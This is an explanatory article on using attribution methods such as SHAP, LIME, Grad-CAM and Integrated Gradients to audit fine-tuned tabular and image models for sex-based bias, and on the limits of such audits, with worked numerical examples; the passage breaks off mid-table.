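# Attribution audits for sex-based bias in fine-tuned image and tabular models, and their limits as a fairness test

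## What sex-based bias in a fine-tuned model is

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. A tabular classifier works on the rows of a table, with one row per person. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether a client's income will exceed 50,000 dollars. An image classifier works on the pixels of an image and might output the probability that the person in a photograph has blond hair or that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. In both settings, sex is a protected attribute, meaning that law or ethics restricts unequal treatment based on it. A model has sex-based bias when sex affects its outputs in a way it should not.

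Developers often build such a model in two stages. Pre-training uses a large, general collection of data to set the model's weights, the numbers that turn inputs into outputs. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples for a specific task. Developers can let fine-tuning change every weight, or freeze most of the network and train only its last layer or a small add-on. This approach is fairly new for tables. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, is pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables. It can classify new rows, with or without fine-tuning, when given labelled example rows alongside them.

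An attribution score measures how much one input feature or pixel contributed to a model's output under a stated method. An attribution audit uses these scores to judge whether sex influences the model's decisions. "Influences" covers three different questions that people often confuse.

### Three questions about sex and a model

Suppose the bank's table has a column for sex. The model makes direct use of sex if its output changes when that entry changes and every other input stays the same. An auditor can determine this with a flip test, which runs each client's row twice, once marked male and once marked female, and compares the outputs. A model that doesn't take the sex column as input can't make direct use of it. Image classifiers usually take only pixels, so the question rarely applies to them.

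Sex-based bias can mean that a model uses information about sex from any source, including proxies. A proxy is an input other than sex that carries information about it, such as marital status in a table or a necktie in a photograph. Auditors look for such information with a leakage test, which tries to predict sex from the model's inputs or from its internal representation (the list of numbers the network computes for each case before producing an output). Kenfack and colleagues ran a leakage test on a small tabular foundation model with census data from Alabama. They withheld one protected attribute at a time (gender, race or age) for the people whose income the model predicted. A separate classifier still recovered the withheld attribute from the representation with an average AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.783 from the raw columns. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member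 of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A leakage test shows only that a model contains information about sex, which the model may not use in its decisions. To find out whether it does, the auditor has to change the signs of sex in the input, for instance by editing a photograph, and see whether the output changes. This is also a flip test, but it is harder to isolate the effect of apparent sex, since an edit such as a new hairstyle changes other things too.

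One form of sex-based bias is a difference in a model's decisions or errors between men and women. An auditor can check for it using only the decisions, the true outcomes and each person's sex. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) calls fairness in this sense distributive and distinguishes it from procedural fairness, which concerns the inputs that a decision rests on. Attribution scores relate to procedural fairness and do not measure how decisions or errors differ between men and women.

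These questions can have different answers for the same model. Dropping the sex column ends direct use, but as Papanikou and colleagues point out, it can increase the influence of proxies. In tests by Kenfack and colleagues, TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2 had the highest average accuracy and were also the least fair, although neither received the protected attribute of the people it scored. Direct use does not always widen a gap. For example, a bank could add points to women's scores to offset an input that understates their income.

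Strong encoding of sex also does not imply a large performance gap between the sexes. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, fitted several small classifiers on top of Rad-DINO, a frozen pre-trained X-ray model, to recognise eight findings. A simple probe predicted the patient's sex from the frozen model's output almost perfectly (AUC 0.997). Yet how strongly the model encoded an attribute did not predict the size of the performance gaps. The clearest evidence is for race, because the early layers encoded it most weakly but produced the largest gaps. Sex shows no such contrast because every combination of layers encoded it strongly (AUC 0.987 or above).

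### The gaps, with numbers

Suppose a bank decides on loans for 100 men and 100 women, and an auditor knows which of them would repay. In real lending, nobody learns whether the applicants a bank rejects would have repaid.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the bank approves | 48 | 28 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 60 |
| Would not repay, but the bank approves | 12 | 12 |
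| All approvals | 60 | 40 |

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for a client who would repay. Then:

- Selection-rate gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = 60/100 − 40/100 = 0.20
- True positive rate gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, woman) = 48/60 − 28/40 = 0.10
- False positive rate gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, woman) = 12/40 − 12/60 = 0.10

Demographic parity holds when the selection-rate gap is zero. Equal opportunity holds when the true positive rate gap is zero, and equalized odds holds when both error-rate gaps are zero.

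A model generally cannot meet all of these at once. If the bank gave women the men's error rates, it would approve 32 of the 40 women who would repay and 18 of the 60 who would not. Both error-rate gaps would be zero, but a selection-rate gap of 0.10 would remain. A bank that never made a mistake would approve 60 men and 40 women, a selection-rate gap of 0.20, the same as in the table. The criteria conflict because the base rates, the shares of men and women who would repay, differ. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, call this conflict the fundamental challenge of the field; it goes away only in trivial cases such as equal base rates. Auditors therefore have to state which gap they are reporting.

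### Where bias gets in

Some of the bias in a fine-tuned model comes from its pre-trained weights. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match pictures with text, without fine-tuning any of them. The models sorted faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into blond and not blond. Blond men are the rarest group in CelebA and typically have the lowest accuracy. Worst-group accuracy averaged 86.2% for models pre-trained on the best dataset by this measure and 78.0% for models pre-trained on a middling one. When only the size of the image network varied, the larger model had lower worst-group accuracy in 16 of 26 comparisons.

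Bias can also enter through the fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues took Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, and removed 70% of the women with long working hours, to imitate women being less willing to report what they earn. They then compared models built on 500 of the remaining rows with models built on 500 rows from the full data. For TabPFN, the selection-rate gap, averaged over sex and race, rose from 0.16 to 0.23 when the women were removed. The fine-tuned version of TabPFN gave the same two figures, so fine-tuning did not change the gap in this test.

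Finally, the gaps depend on the decision threshold, the probability someone chooses as the minimum for a classifier's output to count as a yes. If the bank approves everyone or no one, every gap defined above is zero. Between those extremes, a gap can open or close as the threshold moves through the men's and women's scores, even if the model's weights stay the same. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, note that threshold changes alone can manipulate a false positive rate gap. They set each threshold so that the share of positive predictions matched the true share of positives.

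### Whether pre-trained bias survives fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear model to explain why bias from pre-training might survive fine-tuning. The model scores a case x by the product w·x. For a training example xᵢ with label yᵢ, the gradient of the usual (logistic) loss is (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ)xᵢ, where σ turns a score into a probability. Each step of plain gradient descent therefore moves the weights by some multiple of a training example, so fine-tuning cannot change the weights in any direction that the examples do not span. For instance, if a column is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the model is fine-tuned only on women, the gradient in that column is always zero. The pre-trained weight on sex stays the same and still affects the scores of any men the model is later used on.

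Salman and colleagues ran much the same experiment on faces. They pre-trained a network to tell old from young on a subset of CelebA rich in old men and young women, then fine-tuned it on only women, half old and half young. The network still predicted "old" more often for men, whether they retrained only the last layer or the whole network. When they retrained only the last layer, the bias also remained after fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women, balanced for age.

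Wang and Russakovsky got a more hopeful result by retraining every layer. They pre-trained one network to classify gender, as a deliberately bad starting point, and three others to classify hats, fringes and chubbiness. Then they fine-tuned each on 1,024 images for 11 other CelebA attributes. The gender-trained network had a larger false positive rate gap than the most biased of the other three on only four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags). The difference disappeared with more data, by around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags.

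The make-up of the fine-tuning data also affected the bias. In one test, only 20% of the images with eyebags showed women, and the false positive rate was 46 points higher for men. Raising that share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of AUC. At 40%, the gap was 5 points, but AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.85.

Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers, which probably explain most of it. Salman and colleagues planted an artificial bias, a yellow square on pictures of dogs, and found that balanced fine-tuning data removed it only when all layers could change. But frozen layers do not explain the women-only result, which also held under full fine-tuning. In that case, the data contained no men from whom the network could have learned otherwise.

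Freezing layers preserves what they learned in pre-training, so developers can use it to limit bias. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) describes pre-training a network on synthetic images balanced across groups, then fine-tuning only the last layer, because retraining the full network on biased real photographs could bring the bias back. *BiasFlow* (2026) reports a test in which researchers froze a network trained on CelebA hair colour and reused it to detect smiles. A version whose training had weakened the sex-linked shortcut had a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% on the new task, compared with 74.0% without that training, and a disparity between groups of 5.5%, compared with 9.5%. The researchers call the result mixed and claim no causal explanation for the gains.

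Other recent image studies give auditors little basis for predicting a fine-tuned model's bias from its starting point. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten versions of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same frozen language model and trained the connection for captioning and question answering. None of 28 correlations between bias before and after training was statistically significant. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so this is weak evidence that no link exists. The stronger evidence is that the ten representations became nearly alike in training, with average similarity rising from 0.940 to 0.994.

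*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares starting from a pre-trained model with training from scratch on seven datasets. Pre-training generally raised overall performance but did not consistently narrow the gaps. In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025), fine-tuning on medical data narrowed CLIP's selection-rate and error-rate gaps for ethnicity and language, but it made BLIP-2, another image-and-text model, worse overall. The scores varied widely between runs.

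The evidence for tabular models is thinner. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models*, Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2026) measured six models before and after fine-tuning on nine datasets with protected attributes, but they averaged over attributes, so none of their figures is for sex alone. TabPFN's selection-rate gap was 0.307 both before and after fine-tuning. This calls for some caution, because TabPFN's results for two kinds of fine-tuning, including accuracy, are identical to four decimals. When fine-tuning updated all of TabICL's weights, its gap fell from 0.290 to 0.055, but its accuracy also fell from 87% to 46%, and its equalized odds gap did not improve.

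Tanna and colleagues see a clear trade-off between accuracy and equity, but their figures include an exception. A gentler form of fine-tuning, which imitates how these models work from example rows, cut the OrionBiX model's selection-rate gap from 0.333 to 0.202 and lowered its accuracy by less than half a point. A developer could not have predicted which of these outcomes would occur, so an audit has to test the fine-tuned model itself.

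### What the sex labels record

All of these tests except flipping a recorded column require knowing who is a man and who is a woman. Hospital records and census forms include this information, but image datasets mostly record how a person looked to somebody else. Wang and Russakovsky describe the usual sources. CelebA has a "Male" tag, and they count everyone without it as a woman. FairFace, a collection of faces, has "Male" and "Female" labels. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, researchers infer gender from gendered words in the captions. Wang and Russakovsky add that such binary labels erase people who fit neither category. An audit that uses these labels can't measure how a model treats those people.

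Wrong sex labels also distort the measured gaps. If annotators mislabel 5% of each of two equal groups at random, a true selection-rate gap of 20 points is measured as 18, because each labelled group now includes some members of the other. Real mistakes are unlikely to be random. Annotators probably mislabel people more often when their hair or clothes differ from what the annotators expect, and the measured gap could then be too large or too small.

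Labelling sex from appearance also makes these tests somewhat circular. If an annotator goes by long hair and make-up, the label reflects those proxies. A leakage test that seems to detect sex in an image model may then have detected long hair and make-up, and a flip test on the same cues changes what the annotator used to decide who was a woman.

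## Auditing a tabular model

An attribution audit of a fine-tuned tabular model compares the scores for sex before and after fine-tuning. The scores depend on several choices besides the model, so the auditor should settle those choices first and then leave them alone. The steps, in order, are:

1. Fix the two versions of the model, before and after fine-tuning.
2. Choose the test rows.
3. Choose the attribution method and the background data, which are the reference rows against which the method compares each case.
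4. Compute a score for every feature in every test row.
5. Average the scores separately for men and women, and by outcome.
6. Compare the two versions on the same rows and the same background.

### The models and the test rows

Fixing a version means saving everything that affects its output, which for TabPFN includes the labelled example rows. Some pre-trained networks cannot do the task before fine-tuning because they have no last layer trained for it. For these networks, a reasonable "before" version is the frozen network with only a new last layer trained.

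Both versions need the same output scale, since scores in probability are not comparable with scores in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). They also need the same columns in the same form. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that how a developer encodes a column such as age can change the scores. If the table stores sex as two columns, one for "male" and one for "female", the auditor should treat them as a single feature.

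The auditor should test the model on rows that the developer did not use for fine-tuning. Each row needs a recorded sex, even if the model does not take sex as an input, and a true outcome if the auditor wants to study errors. Companies that have not recorded sex sometimes infer it from names or photographs. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson warn in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023) that such inferred attributes are noisy.

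### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now a standard attribution method for tables. It treats the features as players in a cooperative game and the model's output as the winnings they share. The sharing rule comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Features join the game one at a time, and a feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on joining, over all possible orders:

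φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For any row, the feature scores add up to the model's output for that row minus its average output.

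Most models cannot run with a column missing, so SHAP fills the unknown entries with values from the background data and averages the resulting outputs. A table with ten columns has 1,024 possible sets of known features. Larger tables have too many sets to evaluate, so the software samples them, and the scores vary somewhat from run to run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists sampling these sets, sampling background rows and retraining the model as separate sources of variation.

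Changing the background changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) therefore describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, from which the choice of background selects one.

A linear model makes this easy to see. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent, each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the row's value and the background average. Suppose the bank uses a linear score with a coefficient of 0.20 on sex (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), and 60% of the background rows are men. Then sex gets these scores:

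- Each man: 0.20 × (1 − 0.60) = +0.08
- Each woman: 0.20 × (0 − 0.60) = −0.12

With a background that is 90% men, the same model's attribution to sex is +0.02 for each man and −0.18 for each woman. An auditor who used one background before fine-tuning and the other afterwards could mistake the change in attributions for an effect of fine-tuning.

Small backgrounds cause a milder version of the same problem. The example code in *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a page of SHAP's documentation, uses 100 background rows. In a random sample of 100 from a population that is 60% men, the share of men is typically off by about five percentage points, which moves both of the bank's scores by about 0.01.

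### LIME

LIME is an older method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It fits a simple linear model that imitates the real model near one row. The software makes many altered copies of the row, runs the real model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then looks for the linear model g with the smallest weighted error:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

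Here, f(z) is the real model's output for the altered copy z, and z′ records which of the original row's features the copy keeps. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A feature's LIME score is its coefficient in g.

LIME also limits how many features g may use, to keep the explanation readable. For an audit, the limit should be high enough to include every column, or sex may get no score. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the real model is highly non-linear even close to the row, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggest estimating how well g fits the real model on the altered copies, and an auditor can report this estimate alongside the scores.

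The two methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression of this kind gives Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights. LIME uses different weights, so its scores need not add up to the model's output.

LIME scores are also on a different scale from SHAP scores. The usual LIME software for tables records whether each copy has the same sex as the original. For the bank's linear score, LIME would give sex about +0.20 for a man and −0.20 for a woman, a difference of 0.40, while the SHAP difference is 0.20. An auditor can compare LIME scores across two versions of a model, but a LIME score larger than a SHAP score isn't evidence of more bias.

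### Interventional and conditional SHAP

SHAP has two main ways to fill in the unknown entries. Interventional SHAP draws them from the background data without regard to the known entries. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, draws values that are likely given the known entries, so if the known entry is "man", it fills in working hours typical of men. When the features are independent, both methods give the same scores.

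When they are not, a model that ignores the sex column can get a zero score for sex under one method and a non-zero score under the other. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with two columns that always match. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a weaker link between the columns. In a version with the bank, half of the applicants are men, and full-time workers make up 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The model's output is 1 for full-time workers and 0 for everyone else, so the average output is 0.50.

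With only two features, sex can join either first or second, and its score is the average of what it adds in each case. For a man:

| | Sex joins first | Sex joins after working hours | Score for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |

For a woman, the score for sex is 0 under interventional SHAP and −0.15 under conditional SHAP. The average output is 0.80 for men and 0.20 for women, a gap of 0.60. Interventional SHAP attributes the whole gap to working hours, whereas conditional SHAP attributes half of it to sex.

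Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional scores are the right ones because the question is what happens to the output when somebody changes an input to the program, and the links between the features in the outside world have no bearing on that. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub, then replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than the conditional one. In a second test, on simulated responses to cancer drugs, the conditional ranking recovered more of the genes that determined the response.

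Chen and colleagues also think conditional scores can help detect bias. They trained a linear model to predict deaths in a US health survey without giving it body mass index. Conditional SHAP still assigned some credit to body mass index, because it correlates with inputs the model did use. The same could happen with a sensitive feature a developer left out. They add that simpler checks, such as looking at correlations, can also find inputs that act as proxies for the missing feature.

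Interventional scores are better for detecting direct use of sex, because they are zero whenever changing the sex column never changes the output. However, they rely on running the model on impossible rows, such as a woman in the Adult census data whose relationship to the householder is "husband". The model was not trained on such rows, so its output for them may mean little.

An auditor's "SHAP" scores may be conditional or interventional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated these by assuming that the features are independent, which gives interventional scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who presents Shapley scores say which kind they are.

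### Averaging the scores

An audit produces one score for sex per row, and the auditor has to summarise thousands of them. In the bank's linear example, suppose 60% of the test rows are men, as in the background. Three common summaries give three different answers:

- Signed mean over everyone: 0.60 × 0.08 + 0.40 × (−0.12) = 0
- Mean absolute value over everyone: 0.60 × 0.08 + 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.096
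- Men's mean minus women's mean: 0.08 − (−0.12) = 0.20

The signed mean would be zero even if the coefficient were 100 times larger, because the men's and women's scores cancel out. The mean absolute value shows that sex matters but not whom it favours. It also depends on the proportion of men and women. If 95% of the rows and the background were men, it would fall to 0.019 with no change to the model. The difference between the men's and women's scores recovers the coefficient of 0.20, as a flip test would. In a non-linear model the difference may not exactly match the flip test, but it is still the summary to report.

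*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes checking for demographic parity with the mean absolute SHAP value of the protected attribute, where a value well above zero indicates a violation. This check fails in the full-time example, because the interventional score for sex is zero for every applicant even though the gap in average output is 0.60.

To study the true positive rate gap, the auditor should average attributions over everyone who would repay, including those the bank rejects. Papanikou and colleagues average only over true positives, the people who would repay and whom the model approves. In the earlier loan table, that would leave out 12 of the 40 women who would repay, and their rejection contributes to the gap. For the selection-rate gap, the average should cover all applicants. Averages over approved cases describe how the model arrives at its approvals, which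 may be worth knowing, but they can't explain a difference in who gets approved.

Testing both versions on the same rows lets the auditor subtract the old score from the new one for each row. This removes much of the variation between people, so the auditor can detect smaller changes. The auditor can estimate the remaining uncertainty by randomly resampling the rows many times and recomputing the difference between the sexes each time. If the developer can repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds, those runs show how much of the change is due to chance.

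### An audit on census data

Papanikou and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The forests take sex as an input and predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One was trained on Adult, a dataset from a 1994 survey, and two on 2023 census data from California and Louisiana. Each forest was trained from scratch, so there is no earlier version to compare it with, but the method of explaining cases and averaging by sex is the same.

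The table shows the selection-rate gaps. It also shows the difference between men's and women's mean attribution scores for sex among people the model predicted to be high earners. Positive numbers favour men.

| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
| SHAP difference for sex | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| LIME difference for sex | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |

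Every figure points in the same direction, and Louisiana has the largest on all three measures. The pattern also holds when men are worse off. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, men got the favourable prediction less often (a gap of −0.22), and sex contributed negatively for them.

The sizes are harder to interpret because Adult has a larger selection-rate gap than California but a much smaller SHAP difference. This is probably because Adult has a relationship column, with entries such as "husband" and "wife", that the other two datasets lack. A forest can use that column as a proxy for sex, and interventional SHAP then attributes the effect to the column instead of to sex. LIME ranks the datasets in the same order as the selection-rate gap, but with only three datasets the orders would match by chance one time in six.

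The attribution differences also come from small samples. Adult has 48,842 people and the California data 203,278, but Papanikou and colleagues explained predictions for only 100 people of each sex in each outcome category, and 50 for Louisiana. They tested the selection-rate and error-rate gaps for statistical significance but not the differences in attribution. If the SHAP scores for sex had a standard deviation of 0.05 within each sex, the difference between two averages of 100 people would have a standard error of about 0.007, and Adult's difference of 0.014 would be only two standard errors from zero. Adult's SHAP differences of 0.032 among true positives and 0.004 among false positives are hard to interpret for the same reason.

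The study also illustrates the problem with absolute values. On Adult, the mean absolute LIME score for sex was almost the same for men and women, but the signed means showed that sex mostly counted against women.

Papanikou and colleagues checked the explanations by replacing features with their averages, starting with those each method ranked most important. The predicted probability fell faster than when they replaced features in random order. This is some evidence that LIME and SHAP rank the features sensibly, but it does not test whether the score for sex is the right size.

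### Splitting the gap among the features

So far the audit has looked at the score for sex alone. The same calculation for every feature splits the gap between men and women into parts. Because a row's SHAP scores add up to its output minus a constant, the differences between men's and women's mean scores add up to the gap in average output:

Σᵢ (mean φᵢ for men − mean φᵢ for women) = mean output for men − mean output for women

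The SHAP documentation computes the parts this way. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) instead divides each man's output by the share of men and each woman's by minus the share of women, then computes Shapley values for the result. Because Shapley values scale with the output, averaging them over everyone gives the same parts if both methods use the same output and background. Averaging only over people with the same true outcome splits an error-rate gap instead.

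To split the selection-rate gap into parts, the auditor has to explain the model's decisions, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the auditor explains probabilities instead, the parts add up to the gap in average probability, which can be larger or smaller than the selection-rate gap. The SHAP documentation uses log-odds, so its parts add up to the gap in average log-odds.

Its examples come from a simulation of 10,000 borrowers in which sex has no effect on the true risk of default. In one scenario, women's recorded income is too low by up to 30,000. The model then rates women as riskier, and the split correctly traces the gap to reported income. But the split would look the same if women really did earn less, so the auditor needs outside evidence to tell a recording error from a real difference.

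Two biases can also cancel each other out. In another scenario, the training labels understate how often women default, and the data also understate women's job history. The model can pick up the first bias through a shopping score that correlates with sex. The overall gap is too small to detect, but the split shows opposite gaps from the shopping score and job history. The documentation points out that a woman who doesn't shop at the store in question still gets a worse credit score than she should.

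The documentation's next diagnostic step is to add sex to the model as an input. The shopping score's entire attribution moves to sex, while job history's stays where it was. This suggests that the shopping score's attribution came from biased labels and job history's from a badly measured feature. The results are this clean partly because each tree in the simulated model uses a single feature, so the features cannot interact. Attributions in a fine-tuned neural network are unlikely to separate so neatly.

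Begley and colleagues trained a small neural network on the Adult dataset, then continued training it with a penalty on any change in output when the sex entry changes. The part of the gap attributed to sex fell to zero, but the parts attributed to marital status and relationship rose, and the total gap barely moved, from 0.193 to 0.184. The versions before and after the penalty made the same prediction for more than 98% of the test rows. An auditor who looked only at the score for sex would have reported a great improvement. Checking all the parts avoids this mistake because they must add up to the total gap.

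### Predicting sex from the scores

Another extension tests whether the attribution scores leak the protected attribute. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) compute SHAP scores for one set of rows, train a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from those scores, and measure its AUC on fresh rows. If the scores carry no information about the attribute, the AUC should be about 0.5, and they use a standard statistical test to check whether it is higher.

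A test on the SHAP scores ignores proxies that the model doesn't use, unlike a leakage test on the inputs. In a simulation by Mougan and colleagues, a classifier trained on the inputs could predict the protected attribute, but one trained on the SHAP scores performed near chance (0.5), because SHAP gives an unused column a score of zero.

The test can also find differences that do not appear in the model's outputs. Suppose a model adds two inputs. The first is usually about −2 for men and +2 for women, and the second is the reverse. The totals can have exactly the same distribution for both sexes, even though each person's sex can be inferred from the attribution scores. Mougan and colleagues prove that if the full set of scores is independent of the protected attribute, the outputs are too, but the converse does not always hold.

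Their proof concerns all the scores together, and checking features one at a time is not enough. In their counterexample, two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the output is the first minus the second. The inputs match for everyone in the first group and differ for everyone in the second. Each feature's scores have the same distribution in both groups, so dividing the groups' gap in average output between the features gives zero for each. Yet the output is always 0 in the first group and either +1 or −1 in the second. A bank that approved outputs above 0.5 would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first.

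A classifier that sees both scores can separate these groups perfectly, but only if it can learn a non-linear rule. Logistic regression, which Mougan and colleagues use in their main experiments, would do no better than guessing here. It often did well on real data. For one income model, the AUC was 0.821 with logistic regression and 0.634 with a single decision tree. Any single classifier can miss something, so an auditor should try several and choose the best using rows kept separate from the final test.

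All of their tests on real data compare racial groups, so it is less clear how well the method works for sex. On US census data, they trained a model to predict employment and compared Black people with people whose race is recorded as "Other". The AUC was 0.744 using the SHAP scores but only 0.524 using the model's predictions. In simulations, LIME scores gave similar results to SHAP but were less stable and took much longer to compute.

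When the model takes sex as an input, Mougan and colleagues leave out the score for sex itself, because including it would make the test trivial. In a linear model, even a coefficient of 0.0001 on sex would give men and women different scores for that input and produce an AUC of 1. But without that score, the test can miss the model's direct use of sex. If the bank adds 0.20 to every man's score and the other inputs are unrelated to sex, the remaining scores carry no information about sex and the AUC is 0.5. The guarantee about equal outputs also no longer applies, since it needs the full set of scores. The auditor therefore has to report the score for sex alongside the test.

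The test is also very strict. Almost any model that uses working hours will fail it if men and women work different hours, whether or not that use is justified. *Fairness Audits*, nobias' documentation for software that runs these steps, presents the result as a check for demographic parity, but a model can satisfy demographic parity and still fail. With large samples, even tiny differences become statistically significant. When Mougan and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, the 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.494 to 0.507, so with that much data an AUC of 0.52 would count as a violation. For a fine-tuned model, the change in AUC from the earlier version is more informative than whether the test finds a violation.

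## Auditing an image model

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the model as 150,528 numbers, none of which records the person's sex as a column in a table could. The auditor therefore has to decide what stands for sex. One option is to mark part of each picture, such as the face and hair, and measure how much that part contributes to the model's output. Another is to find features inside the network that carry information about sex and test whether the output depends on them.

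The other steps are the same as for a tabular model, but the auditor must also compute the attribution scores for the same class before and after fine-tuning, because the model can use different pixels to predict "nurse" than to predict "doctor".

### Scoring the pixels

A saliency map shows the attribution scores of an image's pixels as a picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used way to make one for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly its pattern appears at each place. To explain the score yᶜ for class c (the score before the network turns it into a probability), Grad-CAM works as follows:

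1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of yᶜ for every cell of every feature map, meaning how fast the score would change if that cell changed slightly.
3. Average the gradient over the Z cells of each feature map to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)
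5. Stretch the result to the size of the image.

Step 4 discards evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradient to highlight the regions that count against the class. An auditor can make both maps.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so a detail as small as an earring could easily be lost. In VGG-16, an older network that many of these studies use, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, and each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels.

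Integrated Gradients scores every pixel separately. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, written here for pixel i:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

S is the class score, x is the image, and x̄ is a baseline image, often plain black, that represents the absence of features. The software moves from the baseline to the image in small steps, computes the gradient of S at each step, and averages the gradients. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value.

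The averaging matters because the gradient at the image itself can miss an input whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the score rises one for one with an input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input has raised the score by 1. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

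Like SHAP scores, these attributions add up to a difference in output, here between the image and the baseline. The baseline serves the same purpose as background data for a table. It can distort an audit for sex because a pixel that equals its baseline value always scores zero. With a black baseline, black hair or a black suit gets almost no attribution, even if the model relies on it heavily. The auditor should repeat the audit with a different baseline.

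Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and works backwards. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. The process continues layer by layer down to the pixels. Developers use different sharing rules for different layers. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) needed four for a single VGG-16 network in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The auditor has to report the rules and keep them fixed.

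Relevance can be negative. Deuschel, Finzel and Rieger (2020) reproduce a map from a model that classifies faces as young or old, and in that map a smile counts as evidence against "old".

### The share inside a marked region

The simplest summary of a map is the share of relevance that falls inside a marked region:

Region share = relevance inside the region / relevance in the whole image

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines this ratio as relevance mass accuracy and uses it to check that a map highlights the right object. A bias audit turns it round and marks a region that ought not to matter. Suppose a map of a person has 16 cells, and the face and hair fill the middle two columns of the top two rows:

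| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

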